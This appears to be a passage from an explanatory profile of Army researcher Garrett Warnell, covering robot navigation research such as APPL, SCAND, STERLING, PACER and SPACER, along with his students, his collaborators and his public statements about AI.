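The main alternative is end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor readings directly into motor commands. Warnell, Xiao, Bo Liu and Stone reviewed the field in *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (2020) and found that most research on machine learning for navigation took this approach. They objected that such systems need a lot of data, often overfit to it, and are hard to explain. A third of the end-to-end systems they reviewed couldn't navigate to a goal chosen by the user. With APPL, an engineered planner still checks for obstacles, whatever settings the learner picks.

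The case for end-to-end learning is that it takes less engineering and doesn't depend on a fixed planner, so with enough data it might keep improving after parameter learning has reached the planner's limits.

In 2021 Xu, Xiao and colleagues compared an end-to-end policy with a parameter policy in *Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning*. Both were trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulated Jackal. The end-to-end policy chose a speed and turning rate five times a second, and the parameter policy chose new settings for DWA once a second. The researchers trained the policies on 10, 50 or 250 short obstacle courses and tested them on 50 others.

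When trained on ten courses, the end-to-end policy performed best on those courses, about 25 seconds faster than the default planner, but it failed badly on new ones. The parameter policies did only slightly worse on new courses than on the training courses. With 250 training courses, both approaches were about 10 seconds faster than the default planner on new courses, but the end-to-end policy came dangerously close to obstacles more often and finished fewer runs.

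The researchers then ran each policy three times on each of three real courses. One parameter policy used laser scans, and the other used a costmap, a local map of obstacles that the robot builds up over time.

| System | Easy course | Medium course | Hard course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter learning, laser scans | 12.4 s (3 of 3) | 24.2 s (3 of 3) | 23.4 s (3 of 3) |
| Parameter learning, costmap | 11.7 s (3 of 3) | 14.7 s (3 of 3) | 19.0 s (3 of 3) |
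| End-to-end, laser scans | 11.3 s (3 of 3) | 15.2 s (1 of 3) | No finishes (0 of 3) |
| Default planner | 26.5 s (3 of 3) | 29.8 s (3 of 3) | 53.7 s (3 of 3) |

This supports the group's view that parameter learning works better in new places, although three attempts per course is very few. The default planner also finished every run, so the reliability probably came from the planner and the learning mostly added speed. The comparison may have favoured parameter learning somewhat, because both approaches used APPLR's training settings, with only one setting adjusted for the end-to-end policy. It also involved no human teachers, so it doesn't show how well people can teach either kind of system.

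Learned navigation has improved a lot since then. *SocialNav* (2025), a large learned model, beat the next-best system's success rate by 38.3 percentage points in simulated environments it hadn't trained on. In *WayTrace* (2026), a robot travelled through Zurich on four missions of 248 metres to 1.37 kilometres, though an operator had to give it new instructions twice on one of them. WayTrace splits the work into several stages, so it isn't a pure end-to-end system. Still, the poor generalisation of 2021 now looks like a limitation of small networks trained on a few hundred courses, not of learned navigation in general.

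The safety argument has held up better, because an engineered planner is still easier to check than a large network. *APPLV* (2026) combines the two approaches. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, chooses the settings, and a classical planner still issues the commands.

### Transfer to Army platforms

UT Austin reported that research groups led by Stone and Mitch Pryor, a mechanical engineering researcher, moved APPL onto platforms for ARL and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. The university didn't name the vehicles or give any test results.

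An Army Research Laboratory press release from August 2020 describes a test of APPLD on "one of the Army's experimental autonomous ground vehicles", but the published experiments used the Jackal and the BWIBot. The release may be referring to the Jackal. Warnell also said in the release that the vehicle could now get through "other tight corridors" where it had previously failed, but the published tests cover only one corridor. The team planned to test APPLD outdoors with soldiers driving. There is good evidence that the transfer took place, but none on how well APPL worked on an Army vehicle.

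### From simulators to real robots

Robots can practise safely in a simulator, but a policy learned there may fail on a real robot because the simulator gets details such as friction slightly wrong. Stone and his student Josiah Hanna developed grounded action transformation to reduce this mismatch, and Warnell worked with them on later versions. The method uses a small amount of data from the real robot to predict how it would respond to each action. It then replaces the action in the simulator with one that makes the simulated robot respond that way, so the policy trains under more realistic conditions. On a small humanoid robot, the method produced a walk about 43% faster than a leading hand-coded one. One later version treats the problem as imitation from observation, with the real robot as the demonstrator.

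### Driving among people

A robot can avoid every collision and still be rude, for example by cutting between two people who are talking. SCAND (2022), the Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset, collects demonstrations of more considerate driving. Four people drove a wheeled Jackal and a four-legged Spot around the UT Austin campus, and the team recorded 8.7 hours of driving over 25 miles. A policy trained to imitate these drives behaved in a socially acceptable way in tests on a real robot.

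In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) used scenes from SCAND to test whether vision-language models understand what pedestrians are doing. They wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 short, crowded scenes, covering where pedestrians were, how they were moving, and whether they were interacting with the robot. At least five people answered the questions for each scene. A model's score is the average share of those people who chose the same answer.

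The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 0.62, compared with 0.60 for the average person and 0.64 for a simple program that applied handwritten rules to the pedestrians' positions. Because people often disagreed, the highest possible score was 0.74, which would come from always choosing the most popular human answer. The models did better on social questions than on spatial ones, where the best score was 0.56. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

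### Choosing where to drive

Outdoors, a robot must distinguish types of ground as well as avoid obstacles, because its operator may prefer that it use a path even when it could cross a lawn. STERLING (2023) learns these distinctions without human labels. As the robot moves around, it records images of the same patch of ground from different angles, and its motion sensors record how the ground affects its movement. The system learns to represent different views of one patch similarly and to link the ground's appearance to the motion data. A robot using STERLING completed a three-mile hiking trail with only two manual interventions.

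STERLING still needs retraining when the operator's preferences change. *PACER* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) removed that step. The operator supplies three pairs of small terrain pictures and indicates the better terrain in each pair. A network combines these with an overhead view of the surroundings to map how desirable each spot is to cross. If the operator reverses a pair, the map changes immediately. The researchers trained the network partly on images with artificial terrain, to teach it to follow the pictures even on unfamiliar ground.

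They tested PACER on a Jackal robot at four places on campus. With PACER, the robot reached the goal without help and without touching undesirable ground in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 12 for a system that sorts terrain into fixed categories and 6 for STERLING. STERLING often failed by grazing the wrong surface, because it evaluates the ground in patches that can be half pavement and half grass. PACER assumes that the ground is flat, so it can miss a kerb. It also depends on relevant example pictures. In simulated tests in unfamiliar places, 10% of its route crossed the worst terrain when the pictures matched the surroundings and 44% when they didn't.

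PACER knows which terrain the operator prefers but not by how much, which matters when avoiding a little grass would mean a long detour. Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, introduced SPACER, which adds a strength α between 0 and 1 to each pair. The strength determines the difference in cost between the worse terrain and the better one:

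(α + 1)/2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(cost of worse − cost of better))

The two terrains have the same cost at α = 0. Their costs differ by about 1.1 at α = 0.5 and by about 2.9 at α = 0.9. During training, the network learns to produce maps that approximate these targets.

Mao and colleagues measured how much worse SPACER's routes were than the best possible ones on seven aerial maps. SPACER came closest to the best routes on five maps, and PACER did better on the other two. The researchers attributed those two results to chance or to peculiarities of the maps. They planned all the routes in a simulator and didn't drive a robot along them, so SPACER doesn't yet have real-world evidence like PACER's.

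## Whom has he worked with and supervised, and what has he said publicly about AI?

Most of these navigation papers have a student or postdoc as first author, with Warnell and Stone further down the list. This fits UT Austin's description of Warnell's job, which includes working with students on algorithms and experiments, helping write papers, and sitting on dissertation committees.

Warnell sat on the dissertation committees of two doctoral students he had worked with closely, Faraz Torabi and Haresh Karnan, but neither dissertation lists him as a supervisor. At American universities, the supervisor is formally responsible for guiding a student's research, and the committee decides whether the dissertation passes.

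### Students

Torabi's (2021) dissertation, *Imitation Learning from Observation*, lists Stone and Inderjit Dhillon as supervisors and Warnell as one of four other committee members. Torabi wrote that he had done all the research in it with Stone and Warnell. His earlier two-page summary (2019), also titled *Imitation Learning from Observation*, likewise describes Warnell as a collaborator, on BCO and GAIfO, and Stone as an adviser. Warnell co-authored nine of the 13 publications listed on Torabi's website, *Faraz Torabi*.

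Several of the later papers address problems BCO and GAIfO did not solve. GAIfO needs a lot of practice, so Torabi, Warnell and Stone combined it with a learned model of how the agent's actions change its situation. The result, DEALIO, matched or outperformed an existing method on four simulated tasks with far less practice.

Another student, Brahma Pavse, led work on RIDM, which learns from a single demonstration that doesn't include the demonstrator's actions. The agent first learns an inverse dynamics model, as in BCO, and then adjusts it to earn more reward on the task. The team tested RIDM on six simulated tasks, on simulated robot soccer skills such as fast walking and long kicks, and on a real industrial robot arm.

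Eddy Hudson led a project on the mismatch between human and robot bodies. A robot can't simply copy a person's joint angles if its limbs have different proportions, so the project's method, SILEM, learns a correction for differences in features such as joint angles and head height. Simulated humanoids used it to learn to walk from human demonstrations. Most of this research, including most of Torabi's dissertation, was done only in simulation.

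*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024) lists Ashish Deshpande as supervisor, Stone as co-supervisor, and Warnell as one of five other committee members. Karnan thanked Warnell for weekly conversations and research guidance, so Warnell did some of a supervisor's everyday work without the title.

The dissertation presents four algorithms and the SCAND dataset. The publication list on Karnan's website, *Haresh Karnan*, shows Warnell as a co-author of the papers on SCAND and all the algorithms except one, a system that switches between a conventional planner and a learned one when driving among people.

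One of the three algorithms, STERLING, learns to distinguish types of ground. Another, PATERN, extends an operator's preferences to ground that looks unfamiliar. For example, if a robot has learned that its operator dislikes gravel, and a new surface shakes it the same way, the robot can treat that surface as undesirable too.

The third, VOILA, learns to navigate from a video recorded by a demonstrator with a different body, such as a person walking with a camera. The person's camera is higher than the robot's, so the two views never match exactly, even on the same route. VOILA's reward for following the demonstration doesn't depend on the camera's height or angle. The method turns camera images directly into motor commands and worked in simulation and on a real robot. Warnell has therefore worked on both end-to-end navigation and tuning conventional planners.

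Karnan presents all this as research on value alignment, which means making a machine's objectives match what people want. One of his examples is a robot that avoids every collision but tramples a flower bed on the way to its goal. The dissertation doesn't include Warnell's own views on alignment.

UT Austin's *Students* list shows where people who have trained with Stone went next. The table covers six of them who have published with Warnell.

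| Researcher | Time with Stone | Warnell's documented role | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josiah Hanna | PhD, 2019 | Co-author | Postdoc at the University of Edinburgh, later assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Faraz Torabi | PhD, 2021 | Co-author and committee member | Research scientist at Snap |
| Xuesu Xiao | Postdoc, 2019–2022 | Co-author | Assistant professor at George Mason University |
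| Haresh Karnan | PhD, 2024 | Co-author and committee member | Research scientist at Zoox, a self-driving car company |
| Bo Liu | PhD, 2025 | Co-author | Research scientist at Meta |
| Chen Tang | Postdoc from 2023 | Co-author | Assistant professor at UCLA |

It is unclear whether Warnell also sat on Hanna's or Liu's committee.

### Colleagues at the university and the Army

Stone is Warnell's most frequent co-author and has worked with him on nearly every topic since 2017. Warnell's work with Joydeep Biswas, who studies mobile robots at UT Austin, is mostly about outdoor driving and driving among people. Some of that work doesn't include Stone, such as *Visual Representation Learning for Preference-Aware Path Planning*, which Warnell and Biswas published in 2021 with Kavan Sikand and three others.

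Biswas, Warnell, Stone and several students also worked on driving fast over rough ground, where a vehicle may slide or bounce off its intended course. They tried two approaches in 2022. The first uses camera images and motion sensors to learn which command will produce a desired movement on the terrain ahead. The second learns to predict the movement each command will produce, then searches for the best series of commands.

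Xiao was lead author on APPLD, the method that tunes a navigation system from one drive by a human, and worked with Warnell on much of the related research. With 15 others, they also co-wrote a report on the 2022 BARN Challenge, a contest in which robots navigate very tight spaces.

At ARL, Warnell developed Deep TAMER with Nicholas Waytowich and Vernon Lawhern. In the Army's announcement of the method, Lawhern pointed out its main practical problem, that having a person constantly teach an AI system "is infeasible in most situations", as Conant reported. Lawhern wanted to reduce human involvement.

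Jonathan Fink, another Army Research Laboratory researcher, worked on APPLD. In the laboratory's August 2020 release, he said that anyone who has used a video game controller can give the demonstration APPLD requires.

Warnell's project with Rolando Fernandez, Derik Asher and Michael Dorothy, also of ARL, is called "Coordination in Multi-Agent Problem Spaces" and is about machines working with one another. Maupin described its aim as making squads of agents more effective and quicker to adapt to new tasks, places and partners. Stone is the faculty contact. Fernandez also has a tie to UT Austin, since Torabi's dissertation lists him as a member of Stone's laboratory there.

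The researchers were comparing two ways of defining how agents depend on one another. A static relationship is set at the start of the task, so one robot might always scout while two others follow. A dynamic relationship changes during the task, so if the scout got stuck, another robot could take over. Static relationships should be easier to learn but could fail when circumstances change. The team was starting in simulation and planned to move to physical machines. The intended uses were ground combat vehicles and military aircraft. Maupin's 2022 summary gives no results.

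### Public statements

Most of Warnell's published remarks about AI come from Army press releases and university articles, which are meant to promote the work. The exception is an interview with a student newspaper.

In the Army's announcement of Deep TAMER on February 7, 2018, Warnell said that people working in teams with autonomous machines would need quick ways to teach the machines how to behave in new environments. He wanted this teaching to be "as easy and natural as possible". The announcement gave surveillance and search-and-rescue as examples of tasks that might take a team somewhere unfamiliar.

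He also said, "With Deep TAMER, we no longer need the expert programmer," comparing it with the original TAMER, which used hand-designed features. Deep TAMER removes the need to design features by hand, but an expert still has to set up the agent before a non-expert can teach it.

In an interview published on February 16 in The Daily Texan, UT Austin's student newspaper, Warnell was more specific about search and rescue, describing a team in which several robots would do reconnaissance to help people. He said it was uncertain when the Army would use Deep TAMER this way or what that would look like. His long-term goal was for people to be able to train and retrain machines quickly for all kinds of tasks.

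Warnell also cautioned against comparing the system with a human mind, saying that its algorithms were "only very loosely inspired by the brain". But he had enjoyed training it, and said, "I really felt like the computer player was listening to me."

According to a paraphrase in the APPLD release of August 12, 2020, Warnell argued that tuning a conventional navigation system is better than replacing it, because the system becomes more adaptable while keeping its optimality, explainability and safety.

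The argument is partly sound, because an engineer can still read the speed limit that the learner has chosen. But the learner also controls how the planner scores its options, so "optimal" means best according to a score that learning can change. The maze runs with a single learned group of settings also showed that a conventional planner doesn't by itself make a learned system reliable.

Warnell also said that soldiers could help improve autonomous systems just by driving their vehicles as usual. The Army wanted its next generation of combat vehicles to be able to drive themselves off-road, and he expected such techniques to contribute to those vehicles. His comments were about navigation and didn't mention weapons.

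Warnell described what each side gains from the partnership in *UT Leads Defense Research in Robotics*, an undated article published between July 2024 and February 2025. It mentions results presented at a conference in July 2024, and a UT Austin notice dated February 11, 2025 links to it.

Warnell said the Army gets access to "world-class research talent" and can learn from and influence basic research. The university's researchers, he said, get to work on "some of the most challenging and fun problems in their field", and their results inform the Army's understanding of the science. He added that, because of the Army's size, "the potential for impact is huge".

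The article reports that more than 150 students have worked on Army-funded projects at UT Austin, which supports the point about access to talent. But that access doesn't necessarily lead to recruitment. All six former students and postdocs in the table went to companies or universities rather than the Army.

In none of these statements does Warnell discuss AI alignment, catastrophic risk, autonomous weapons or regulation.
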